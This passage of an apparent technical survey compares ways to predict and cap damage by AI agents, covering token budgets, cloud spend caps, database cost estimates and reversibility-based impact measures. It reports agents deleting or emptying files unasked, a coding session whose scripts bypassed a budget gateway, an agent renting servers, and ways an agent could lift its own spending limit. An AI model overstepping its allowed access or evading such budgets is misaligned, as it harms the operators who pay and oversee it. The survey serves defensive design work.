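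Work on reversibility often deliberately leaves out resource use. *Revisable by Design* (2026) excludes tokens and elapsed time from its description of an agent's state because nobody can recover them, so they don't affect decisions about what to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* treats an unnecessary read as an efficiency problem and calls an agent "safe" only if it takes no irreversible action without approval. Both choices suit the papers' purposes, but under either one, an hour of wasted database time doesn't count as damage.

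### Checking for damage afterwards

A better test of a predictor would compare it with independently measured damage. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides such measurements for coding agents. Each of its 150 tasks has one program that checks whether the agent did the work and another that checks for a particular harm. In one task, the agent must append one file to another with a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. Some agents do this by emptying the second file, which nobody asked them to do.

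Four leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of cases they caused the harm while completing the task. That second rate ranged from 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These rates don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark only from tasks that had led an agent to do harm. They had models reword ordinary tasks up to five times to produce that result. People who checked a sample of 25 tasks judged 84% of them valid. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks designed to contain traps. It found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% when the request was ambiguous.

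VeriHarm's programs inspect only the files and settings that remain after the agent finishes. The most common harms are acting on the wrong targets and deleting or emptying files, followed by corrupting data and loosening permissions. The published categories include no harm from excessive resource use, so an agent could keep its processor fully busy for the ten minutes each run allows and still pass if it left the files alone. Each check also returns only yes or no, so losing one log file can count the same as losing a whole folder. The tasks could still help test whether a reversibility score predicts deletions, but Chen and colleagues used them only to compare agents.

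*ClashBench* (2026) includes shared resources. In each of its 268 cases, another task is already using something the agent's task needs, and some cases involve slowed performance or an exhausted quota. The researchers count a conflict only if the agent's task succeeds when the resource is free, fails or falls short while the other task holds it, and recovers once the resource is released. This is a sensible way to show that one task delayed another. However, the benchmark tests whether agents disrupt the other task to get the resource, not whether they use too much of it.

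### Predicting what an action will break

Models can also learn to predict an action's effects before it runs. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained a small language model to predict which parts of a larger system a code change would break. To create training data, they made many changes to simulated systems, recorded what each one broke and restored the system before the next.

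They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted breakages that happened) and recall (the share of actual breakages that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a change breaks four components and the model flags five, three of them correctly, its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is about 0.67. On simulated systems it had not trained on, the model had an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for the usual method, which follows the recorded dependencies between components and marks everything connected to the change.

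Following the dependencies worked better when the records were complete, while the model was better at finding failures caused by unrecorded connections. Those failures were still hard to predict in real software libraries, where the model's F1 for them was only 0.198 even with extra information about how each component used the changed code.

Su and colleagues also turn the predictions into decisions. They run the model several times and take the share of runs that name a component as the probability that it will break. The agent should update a component in advance if

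probability of breaking > cost of updating / cost of the damage.

If an update costs $20 and a failure would cost $400, the threshold is 5%. A permission system could use a similar rule to decide when a query is worth a human's attention.

Unlike the SafeLife results, the F1 scores are direct evidence about prediction, because they compare a forecast made before each action with what then happened. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) also checks forecasts for individual actions, using a language model to judge whether each forecast described the right change to a simulated world. In both papers, the forecasts cover what an action changes, but not how long it takes or what resources it uses. Su and colleagues classify every component as either working or broken, so a checkout that takes ten times as long as usual counts as working unless it fails one of their checks.

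## Budgets and meters for AI agents

A company can limit overconsumption without accurately predicting how much each action will use by setting a budget, which is a fixed total of some resource that an agent may use for a whole task. Software outside the agent enforces the budget. An agent limited only to 20,000 tokens per model call can still use 20 million tokens in a thousand calls. A budget of 100,000 tokens would stop it after five calls of that size.

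### Reserving before spending

To keep the last call from overshooting the budget, the software has to work out beforehand the most each call could use. That is fairly easy for a call to a language model, because the software can count the tokens in the prompt and set a maximum length for the reply. Each call then goes through five steps:

1. **Quote:** add the prompt's tokens to the maximum length of the reply.
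2. **Reserve:** subtract the quote from the balance, or refuse the call if the balance is too low.
3. **Run** the call.
4. **Charge** the tokens that the call used.
5. **Release** the rest of the reservation back into the balance.

Suppose the shop gives its agent 100,000 tokens to find out why the September report is too low, and limits replies to 8,000 tokens. The agent starts a child agent, a second agent that does part of the task.

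| Event | Reserved | Used | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call, with a 12,000-token prompt | 20,000 | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| Second call, which produces a broken query | 30,000 | 25,000 | 60,000 |
| Retry of the second call | 30,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Child agent checks the refunds | 20,000 | 17,000 | 18,000 |
| Next call, with a 28,000-token prompt | 36,000 needed | Refused | 18,000 |

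The task has used 82,000 tokens, and no sequence of calls could have taken it past 100,000.

That guarantee disappears if a retry resets the budget. Forty failed calls of 25,000 tokens each would use a million tokens, yet the balance would never fall below 75,000. It also disappears if each child agent gets its own budget instead of a share of its parent's. An agent and its five children could then use 600,000 tokens in total, and if each child started five more, the total could reach 3.1 million.

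*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) therefore requires the budgets an agent hands out to fit within its own. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's balance, as in the table. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead charges everything a child uses to the child, its parent and every agent further up the chain.

### Two calls at once

Agents often make several calls in parallel, so the software has to reserve tokens as well as check the balance. Suppose 35,000 tokens remain and two calls each have a quote of 30,000. If the software checks both before charging either, both pass, and together they could use 60,000. If it reserves 30,000 for the first call, only 5,000 remain available, so the second has to wait or fail.

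Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested budgets on agents that delegated work to others. The agents overshot the budget in all 30 runs when they shared a counter without protection against simultaneous updates, and in none when the counter was locked. For a single agent, four lines of ordinary Python worked as well as Khan's specialised library. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports, but chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the collection doesn't show how common overruns are.

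Khan's default method quoted cautiously, reserving an average of about six times what a call eventually used, so it could refuse an affordable call when the balance was low. Counting the tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brought reservations close to actual use, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Khan also warns that some models produce hidden reasoning tokens that count towards the bill but not towards the limit on the reply. This may vary by provider, since Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes its limit on each request as a hard cap on generated tokens.

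If a connection fails after a call has started, the amount the call used may be unknown. *Agent libOS* then counts the full reservation as used unless it has a better measurement.

Servers and database queries are harder to quote than model calls. A guaranteed upper limit on rows or a 60-second timeout could serve as the quote for a query, though the query may use far less.

### How much a task needs

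Setting a budget for a whole task also requires an estimate of its normal use, which varies widely. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. The most expensive of a model's four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. At the extreme, one run used 30 times as many as another on the same task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which repeated each task ten times, also found wide differences between identical runs.

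Asking an agent to estimate its own token use helps only a little. Bai and colleagues let models inspect the code before predicting, but the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the predictions were generally too low. Human ratings weren't much better. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

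A trial run gives a better estimate of what a task will cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one 11-cent run of a new task was enough to predict its spending under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a measurement. Token use also depends on how the request is worded, and rose by about 30% when a plain description replaced a full specification. A trial run is more useful for a report that the shop produces every month than for an investigation it needs only once.

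Suppose the September investigation usually takes between 60,000 and 120,000 tokens. A budget of 90,000 might stop half the runs, while a budget of a million would stop almost none but allow a lot of waste. Anthropic suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of past use, which about one in a hundred similar tasks would exceed.

The loss from stopping expensive runs may be smaller than it looks. In Bai and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded most often at intermediate levels of spending, and in the most expensive runs they more often went back to view and edit the same files.

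### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed budget system of this kind. The system divides a task into subtasks, each of which can receive its budget only once.

Before the task starts, the operator's software, called the host, loads a fixed map of the subtasks. The map specifies their order, the tools allowed in each and how to check that each is complete. The agent can change its plan within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks, because each new one would bring new tokens. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the result against the company's own records instead of relying on the agent's report, then releases the next subtask's budget. The agent gets no new tokens for retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask.

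Every call to a model or tool passes through a gateway, which handles the reservations and charges and checks the result before the agent receives it.

A subtask needs a larger budget than the number of tokens it will use, because each reservation has to fit as well:

tokens needed = max(total used, largest value of [used so far + next quote]).

Suppose a subtask makes two calls, quoted at 20,000 and 24,000 tokens, that actually use 8,000 and 10,000. The subtask uses 18,000 tokens in total, but its second call can start only if the budget covers the 8,000 already used plus the 24,000 quoted, or 32,000. Chen and colleagues calculate this figure for ordinary past runs and take a high value, starting from the 95th percentile. If the first call's quote is higher, they use the quote instead, and then add 2%.

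The host sets aside 10% of the task's total as a recovery pool for subtasks that run out of tokens or get stuck. All subtasks share the pool, and the whole run gets at most three recovery attempts. If the total is a million tokens, ordinary work gets 900,000 and recovery gets 100,000. Unused recovery tokens return to the pool, but nothing else can refill it. At every moment,

total = used + reserved + held by subtasks + unassigned + recovery pool.

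The researchers tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. The comparison agent had the same map of subtasks but no token budgets.

| Model | Tasks completed without budgets | With budgets | Mean tokens without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76% | 76% | 179,400 | 179,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 86% | 139,300 | 137,400 |

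The budgets therefore barely affected ordinary work. The differences between settings come from a handful of tasks. With Qwen, the agent with budgets completed two more airline tasks and two fewer retail ones. Token use rose by 9% on Qwen's telecom tasks and fell by 20% on its banking tasks. Chen and colleagues designed the system mainly to protect against deliberate attempts to exhaust an agent's resources. In tests of these attempts, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it.

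These results depend on favourable conditions. The researchers calibrated the budgets separately for each model and setting, using similar tasks, and someone had to write the maps in advance. Writing a map is easier for a task with predictable steps, such as refunding an airline ticket, and harder for tracing a wrong sales figure, because nobody knows beforehand which steps will explain the error.

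The guarantee on the total also assumes that nobody tampers with the host, that the agent can't get around the gateway, and that the model's provider enforces the limit on replies and reports usage accurately. The scripts that dev112's Codex session wrote would have broken the assumption about the gateway, because they called paid services directly.

The budget counts only model tokens. Separate limits cap each run at 400 tool calls and about 35 minutes, and each call at 120 seconds. An agent could run heavy queries for most of those 35 minutes and use few tokens, because a query uses none until its output enters the next prompt. The paper doesn't cover side effects in outside systems that the host can't observe.

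### Limits in agent products

Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents. All had limits on the number of rounds and on running time, and seven fully supported token limits. None had a rule for dividing a budget among child agents.

Many products leave users to set the budget. By default, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, caps each request to its agent service at 75 rounds and one hour but doesn't limit tokens. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time for agents that run on the company's software. These caps are all off by default.

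One of Anthropic's two kinds of budget, the task budget, gives the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can finish before they run out. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Each new message from the user starts a new budget. The budget counts each piece of text only once, even if the model receives it again in later rounds. Ten rounds that each add 1,000 tokens therefore use 10,000 tokens of the budget, although the model receives 55,000 in total.

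A session budget is an enforced dollar limit that also covers spending by child agents. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates one with a market research agent. The limit was 10 cents, but the session stopped at 12 cents because Anthropic's platform lets the current model request finish before pausing the session. The limit applies only to the price of model tokens, so it would not have stopped the DN42 agent from renting servers.

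### Do cloud spending limits stop spending?

Many cloud budgets only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describe both kinds:

| Control | Covers | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | An organisation or project | Sends a notification, and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | An organisation or project, per month | Refuses further requests |
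| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Spending on a billing account or project | Sends a notification, and services continue |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, per month | Pauses new use of that service |

Spending can slightly exceed even the hard limits, because both companies take time to add up usage. Google bills the customer for the excess and lets requests already in progress finish. Its caps also don't stop charges for computing and storage already in use. Google Cloud (2026) introduced these caps as a preview in July, and they cover only four services.

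Hard limits can also be removed. In the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, OpenAI's customers reported that limits that used to block requests were gone. Baker (2026) reports in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* that OpenAI removed them earlier in the year and restored them on July 22. dev112's Codex session ran up its OpenAI charges three days before the limits were restored, which may explain why dev112's spending limit didn't stop the charges.

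A monthly limit is poorly suited to controlling spending on a single task. If the shop sets the limit at $2,000 to cover all its ordinary work, one agent can spend all of it on the first night, and everyone else's requests then fail until the limit resets or someone raises it.

### Limits on processors and memory

Operating systems have long had limits that apply to any program, including one an agent starts. On Linux, an administrator can put the agent's programs in a control group and cap their combined use of processors and memory. The programs run more slowly when the group reaches its processor cap, and the system may kill one or more of them if the group exceeds its memory cap.

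Suppose the agent's computer has 16 processors and the cap is two. A command that would have kept all 16 busy for an hour might now take eight hours, but the other 14 remain free for other programs. The cap prevents most of the delay on that machine without any prediction. But it doesn't limit total processor time, because the command can use two processors indefinitely. *Agent libOS* adds budgets for total processor time and peak memory.

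These limits cover only the computer they run on. The noon query runs mostly on the database server, so the agent's own machine would be nearly idle while the checkout stalled. The shop would also need a limit on the database server.

### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of accounts and runs programs that can change it. The network meters every operation in units called gas, and each kind of operation uses a set amount. Someone who submits a program sets a gas limit and must have enough money to cover it. The network subtracts gas at each step and doesn't charge for what is left over. If the gas runs out, the network cancels the program's changes but keeps the fee.

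A meter can stop a program without anyone predicting how long it will run. But the meter is accurate only if its charges match the resources each operation uses, and Ethereum's charges have drifted from them. When Ethereum began in 2015, it charged 3 gas for adding two numbers and 50 for reading a stored value. Reads turned out to take far more computing time than that charge implied, and they became slower as the stored data grew. The developers raised the charge for a read to 200 gas in 2016 with a change called EIP-150 and to 800 in 2019 with EIP-1884. In 2021, EIP-2929 raised it to 2,100 for the first read of a value in each transaction, while the charge for an addition was still 3.

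A fixed list of charges for an agent's tools would become outdated in the same way. If the shop set the charge for scanning the orders table when the table had 2 million rows, the charge would be about a hundred times too low at 200 million. Charging for the rows read or the seconds used would avoid much of this problem. Changing the charges can also break existing budgets. Some Ethereum programs relied on fixed gas allowances that became too small when the gas charged for operations rose.

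### A job that stops just before the end

A strict budget sometimes stops an agent just before it finishes useful work. Suppose a report is worth $50 to the shop, and its agent has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget and needs another 50 cents to finish. If the agent stops for good, the shop has wasted $9.90 and doesn't get the report.

Pausing an agent when it reaches its budget limit is better than cancelling it. In Avilla's example, the agent had written nothing when it reached the 10-cent limit, but its files and conversation remained. After Avilla raised the limit to $5, it continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. A recovery pool similarly lets an agent continue, but without waiting for a human. AWS's documentation on agent costs recommends slowing an agent down in stages before stopping it.

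An agent may always seem to need only another 50 cents to finish. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved, so heavy token use is weak evidence that success is near. Capping the number of budget extensions at least limits the loss. Pausing an agent can also do harm if it leaves changes half finished or a server running.

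### A cheap action that holds a lock

Suppose the agent changes one row in the orders table and keeps it locked for three minutes while deciding on its next step. The change takes a few milliseconds of processor time. If 20 other requests for that row arrive evenly over the three minutes, they wait an average of 90 seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. The action would barely count against a budget for tokens or processor time.

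The shop could meter how long each task holds the lock and allow, for example, ten seconds. PostgreSQL has a related setting that closes a session left idle during a transaction. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes limits on requests, tokens and how long a user's connections stay open, because an agent can exhaust a service in one way while staying within the other limits. But these limits apply at AWS's gateway and don't measure locks inside a database.

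Even a perfect meter for lock time would charge the same amount when nobody else was waiting for the row.

### Many agents within their budgets

If the shop runs 40 agents with a budget of $25 each, they can spend $1,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. A shared budget would cap the total at $600 if every agent drew on it. Sharing a budget across providers is harder. As Baker points out, each provider's limit covers only what that provider bills, and dev112's session had sent work to both OpenAI and Google.

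A shared total doesn't prevent congestion either. Forty agents could each start a modest query at noon and stall the checkout while using very little of the day's budget. Preventing this requires a limit on use per second or minute, or admission control in the database. Ethereum limits both the gas each program can use and the total gas in each block, the batch of transactions it processes together. Since 2021, the basic price of gas has also risen after any block that is more than half full, so the same work costs more when the network is busy.

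AWS can also keep a running total across an agent's actions, for example to block a small purchase that would push the session over its budget. These rules are written in a new language called Dogwood. InfoQ (2026) warns that a rule that works when actions run one after another can fail when they run in parallel, as Khan's unprotected counter did.

### An agent that can raise its own limit

A budget can't reliably limit an agent that can change it. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a single command that deletes an organisation's hard limit. The command requires an administrator's key. If that key were in a file the agent could read, as dev112's ordinary keys were, the agent could remove the limit.

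Agents can also get around budgets in less obvious ways. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances for child agents, so an agent with 35,000 tokens left could have given a child −50,000 and raised its own balance to 85,000. The developers fixed this in the next version. Docker keeps its counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them, and a new session gets a new budget. An agent that can restart the server or open sessions therefore has no effective limit.

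Rules based on the type of action work well here. Changing a limit, restarting the meter and opening a new account are recognisable actions that few tasks require, so the shop can deny them or reserve them for a human. The rules have to cover scripts as well as direct commands. It is safest to keep the administrator's key off any machine the agent can use.

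## Cost estimates and impact measures compared as predictors of damage

No published study appears to have tested a database's cost estimate and an impact measure on the same actions. Researchers have checked cost estimates against running times, and impact measures mostly against broken objects in simulated worlds, so any comparison is indirect. A direct test would record both numbers before each action, run the actions on a copy of a busy database, and measure the money spent, the delay to other users and the data lost.

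### What counts as better prediction

One predictor can be better than another at ranking actions by harm, estimating how much harm each one does, or identifying the few worst actions.

| Actual damage | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 | $0 |
| $10 | $2 | $10 |
| $100 | $3 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $4 | $50 |

A ranks the four actions perfectly by damage, but its amounts are useless for setting a budget. B predicts the damage exactly for three of the actions but greatly underestimates it for the most harmful one. A reviewer with time to check only one action would therefore choose the one that causes $10,000 of damage using A, and the one that causes $100 using B. B isn't much use for setting a budget either, because it predicts a total of $160 and the actual total is $10,110.

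Database cost estimates are usually close but sometimes miss a very heavy query. Reversibility scores for tool calls at best rank actions, without estimating how much damage each would do.

A predictor of damage also has to be available before the action runs. A database can usually estimate a query's cost within milliseconds, but shell commands and Python scripts have no optimizer to do this, so cost estimates cover only some of an agent's actions. Exact relative reachability takes far too much computation for a real database. Researchers instead use reversibility scores, which mostly come from prewritten tables, so they are quick to look up and cover any tool listed.

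### Six actions

The online shop's agent might take any of the six actions below. Three simple checks judge each one:

- The type-based rule allows reads and additions, and asks a human before any deletion.
- The cost check flags any action with an estimated running time of more than a minute on an otherwise idle database.
- The impact measure flags an action if nobody could restore the stored data afterwards.

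| Action | Damage | Type-based rule | Cost estimate | Impact measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute join on the live order database at noon | Delay | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The same join on an idle copy at night | None | Allows it | False alarm | Allows it |
| Deleting one customer's record, with no backup | Lasting loss | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Adding a column to the busy orders table | Delay | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
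| A two-hour job costing $40 that the user wanted | None | Allows it | False alarm | Allows it |
| 1,000 cheap reads in a minute | Delay | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

These actions are invented and include several that are hard to judge, so the number of correct answers in each column does not measure how often each check would be right in practice. The reasons for the errors are more useful.

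The joins at noon and at night have the same estimated cost, but only the one at noon does damage, because the delay depends on who else is using the database. The impact measure allows both because neither changes any data. It gives the correct result for the join at night, but only because it doesn't include delay.

Deleting a record takes a few milliseconds of work, so the cost estimate is tiny although the loss is permanent. Adding a column also takes very little work but requires a lock on the whole table. If a long read is already using the table, the command waits for it to finish, and in PostgreSQL later queries on the table then wait behind the command. A cost estimate measures only work, so it leaves out the damage caused by this waiting. The impact measure allows the command because someone can remove the column later.

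The cost estimate for the $40 job may be accurate, but the job causes no loss because the user wanted the result and would have paid for it anyway. An impact measure that included the shop's bank balance would have raised the same false alarm.

All three checks apply to one action at a time, so they miss the thousand reads. A thousand reads a minute is about 17 a second. The database in the earlier queueing example could handle 10 a second, so the queue grows for as long as the reads continue.

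The type-based rule and the impact measure give the same result for all six actions. They would differ on deleting a record that a recent backup could restore, because the rule would still refer that deletion to a human.

A more detailed impact measure could flag the noon join, but only with a prediction of how long the join will run. An impact measure therefore needs the cost estimate as one of its inputs to predict this kind of damage.

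### Arguments about cost estimates

A cost estimate's main advantage is that anyone can check it. It has a unit, such as seconds or bytes, and the database can measure the actual figure after every run. Errors are soon found, and a learned predictor can train on them. Amazon tested its predictor on 27 million queries from real customers, and no impact measure has comparable evidence to support it.

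Cost estimates also address a weakness of current agents. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examines the security of six systems that answer questions by querying databases. It points out that these agents plan queries without a reliable check on cost. In its example, a user asks an agent to compare every customer with every similar customer, and the agent joins a table of 30 million rows to itself.

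That join could involve up to 900 trillion pairs of rows. At a billion pairs a second, it would take more than ten days. A one-minute limit would stop this mistake even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, because the estimate would still be 15 minutes.

Smaller mistakes are harder to catch, and the estimates are least reliable for the heaviest queries. In Pathak's test, predictions for the 22 longest queries were generally too low. An attacker can also make estimates less accurate by adding skewed data. Wang and colleagues note that a few skewed values in a join column can increase a query's resource use by orders of magnitude. For example, if 10,000 rows in each of two tables share the same value, joining them on that column produces 100 million rows. If the attacker added the matching rows after the database last updated its statistics, the estimate won't account for them.

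A more basic objection is that cost is only one part of damage. A cost estimate omits the value of the work, the current load on the database and any lasting loss. The first two omissions cause false alarms, as with the $40 job and the join at night, and a company can reduce these by adding information about load or asking the user. But even a perfectly accurate estimate of running time would not account for the loss of the deleted record.

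### Arguments about impact measures

Impact measures have the clearest advantage over cost estimates in predicting lasting loss, because the harm depends on whether anyone can undo the action. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) show how much this can vary. They gave small language models tasks with hidden hazards, such as freeing disk space, on nine kinds of database. After each mistake, they tried to recover the data using only what the database keeps by default.

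None of the 432 trials on Cassandra ended in permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15% of those on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra automatically saves a copy of a table before emptying or dropping it. The figure for MySQL may be too high for a real server, because the researchers had cleared a log from which an administrator might have recovered some of the data. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

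The same command can therefore cause a brief disruption on a database with saved copies and permanent damage on one without them. A type-based rule or a cost estimate would not distinguish the two cases, but an impact measure could if its description of the world included the saved copies.

Kaya and colleagues also tested restricted accounts, set up mostly as the database makers recommend. These accounts couldn't drop tables but could usually still delete rows. On four of the databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, agents with restricted accounts lost almost as much original data as agents with unrestricted ones. Sorting actions by type therefore has a weakness even for deletion, because an account that needs to delete some rows can delete the wrong ones.

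The evidence that reversibility predicts harm is weaker than it first looks. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded attacks, their software stopped 11 more harmful actions than a read/write rule, but all 11 depended on the assumption that an agent could leak data by visiting a web page. When they treated web visits as ordinary reads, their software did no better than the read/write rule. The advantage came from a rule about leaks and had little to do with judging whether someone could undo a change to stored data.

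An impact measure also depends on what the designer includes. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, list six factors that make an otherwise similar action more or less harmful:

- how harmful its direct result is
- how many people or things it touches
- how vulnerable they are
- how many other systems depend on the affected part
- whether someone can review it before it takes effect
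- whether anyone can reverse it

The fourth factor comes closest to covering a stalled database, since the checkout depends on the orders table. But the six factors don't include the time or computing power an action uses. Shang and colleagues used the factors to test whether agents notice risks, so their results don't show how well the factors predict damage.

An impact measure that includes everything that matters can penalise the agent for almost anything it does. Lindner and colleagues consider this less of a problem for atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, than for typical ones, which an agent needs for many tasks. A query is a typical action for a database agent. The designer has to decide how much delay matters, because a measure that ignores waiting times misses the noon join, and one that counts every change in them penalises every query.

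Impact measures are also hard to check. If a measure gives an action a score of 0.27, no bill or running time can show afterwards whether that score was right. Reversibility is an exception, because researchers can carry out the action, try to recover the data and count the missing rows, as Kaya and colleagues did. Researchers could use those records to test reversibility scores, much as they use running times to test cost estimates.

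### Rare damage and false alarms

Damaging actions are rare in ordinary work, so a larger share of a predictor's alarms will be false in use than in a balanced test. Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 do damage. A predictor catches 7 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only 7 of its roughly 107 alarms (6.5%) are right.

In general, if a share p of actions do damage, the predictor catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

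share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Catching all ten damaging actions would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the predictor could flag only 7 of the 9,990 harmless actions, or 0.07%.

Existing checks raise many false alarms. In Waghmare and Sufi's harmless runs, their software would have asked for approval on 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or about 22%. The read/write rule would have required approval on 1,895. At a 22% false-alarm rate, 10,000 actions with 10 damaging ones would produce more than 2,000 alarms, and fewer than one in 200 would flag a damaging action.

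Overall accuracy hides this problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested a probe that reads a language model's internal state just before a tool call and predicts how risky the call is. For one model, the probe classified 90.3% of 987 calls correctly. But 818 of its correct predictions were for low-risk calls, so labeling every call low-risk would have been correct at least 82% of the time. Only 24 of the correct predictions were for medium-risk calls, which were much rarer and harder to identify.

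A predictor can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. If a human review costs $1 and each damaging action costs $500, reviewing all 107 flagged actions costs $107 and could prevent $3,500 of damage. This assumes that the reviewer recognises all 7 damaging actions. In Anthropic's study of professional testers, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and at that rate the reviewer would stop about one of the 7. Automatically blocking every flagged action would stop all 7, but the shop would also lose the value of about 100 harmless actions.

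### Caps and saved copies

For damage that builds up during an action, a cap avoids most of this problem. A 60-second timeout applies to all 10,000 actions but stops only those that run longer than 60 seconds. Because the timeout doesn't rely on a prediction, a light query that a predictor would have wrongly flagged usually finishes. The timeout can still cancel a long job that the user wanted, or a light query on a very busy database.

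A cap works when the harm is roughly proportional to how long the action lasts. If a query would have stalled the checkout for 20 minutes, stopping it after one minute prevents most of the delay. A cap also works for a rented server or a lock, if the software measures the money spent or how long the lock is held. Deleting a record, by contrast, takes milliseconds, and the whole loss has happened once the deletion is final.

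The nearest equivalent for deletion is a saved copy. Cassandra saves one before every command that empties or drops a table, so nobody has to predict which of those commands are mistakes. In scripted tests of 22 kinds of mistake on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, Kaya and colleagues found that the minimum backups that the databases' makers recommend could restore all the protected rows.

Saved copies take up storage, and restoring one can't retract a message or data that someone outside the company has already seen. The copies also become harder to use as other people keep working. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. In another, removing a table that an agent had created also removed a row that someone else had since added to it.

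### Combining the two

The errors in the six-action table suggest using cost estimates for delay and a test of reversibility for lasting loss. To reflect the current load, the shop could estimate the total delay to other people as

estimated running time × requests per second × extra wait per request.

Suppose the noon join runs for 20 minutes while 8 requests arrive per second, and it delays each one by two seconds. The total delay is 1,200 × 8 × 2 = 19,200 seconds, or more than five hours. On the idle copy at night, no other requests arrive and the delay is zero, so the check would now give the correct result for both joins.

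The two tests should remain separate because the problems they detect need different responses. The shop can postpone a heavy query until the evening, but postponing a mistaken deletion doesn't help unless someone reviews it or makes a backup in the meantime. If the software added the two results together, nobody could tell from a high score which response was needed.

Using both tests, the shop would correctly judge the two joins, the deletion and, if it runs on its own rented machine, the $40 job. It would still miss the new column, because the command does almost no work, and the thousand reads, because each one does little. It could deal with these by limiting how long a command may wait for or hold a lock and how many queries may run per minute. Errors in the cost estimate also affect the load calculation. If the estimated running time is a thousand times too low, the predicted delay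 is only about 19 seconds, so the shop would still need a timeout.

Database schedulers such as Q-Cop and Redshift's workload manager take other queries into account, and Waghmare and Sufi's software tests reversibility. No published system for agents appears to do both. Two lines of work come close, but neither measures load on a shared resource.

### Probability, consequence and reversibility

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by multiplying the probability that it is wrong by how bad the consequence would be. If a search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with consequences of 0.05 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, their scores are 0.01 and 0.18. To calculate the consequence, the software takes a fixed severity for each tool and scales it by quantities such as the number of records, the amount of money or the cost of undoing the action.

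The software then uses the score and the cost of each possible check to choose whether to run the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a human. Reversibility doesn't change the score, but it limits the choices. For example, an irreversible payment can't be tried in the sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one seriously harmful error. All the methods except the first had the same computing budget for checks.

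| Method | Tasks with serious harm | Actions sent to a human |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rank by probability of error | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL without different checks for reversible and irreversible actions | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a running budget for risk | 11.8% | 4.3% |

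In the simulation, removing the part that depends on reversibility more than doubled the share of tasks with serious harm, which supports treating reversibility as a separate test. However, the simulation assumed how well each check works. It also gave the software a noisy version of each action's true consequence, so it doesn't show that anyone can estimate consequences in a real system.

The simulation also does not test harm from consumption. Reads made up 58% of the actions, and Zhang and colleagues gave most of them a consequence between 0.02 and 0.20. Only errors with a consequence of at least 0.45 counted as serious, so a read could almost never do serious harm, and the noon join would have been harmless by assumption.

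The running budget made the results worse because it added up small predicted risks. Once a task had used up its budget, the software checked low-risk actions late in the task, which left fewer checks for dangerous actions elsewhere. Budgets for money or tokens add up actual use, and going over the limit is itself the harm they are meant to prevent, so this result doesn't count against them.

### Pricing each action like insurance

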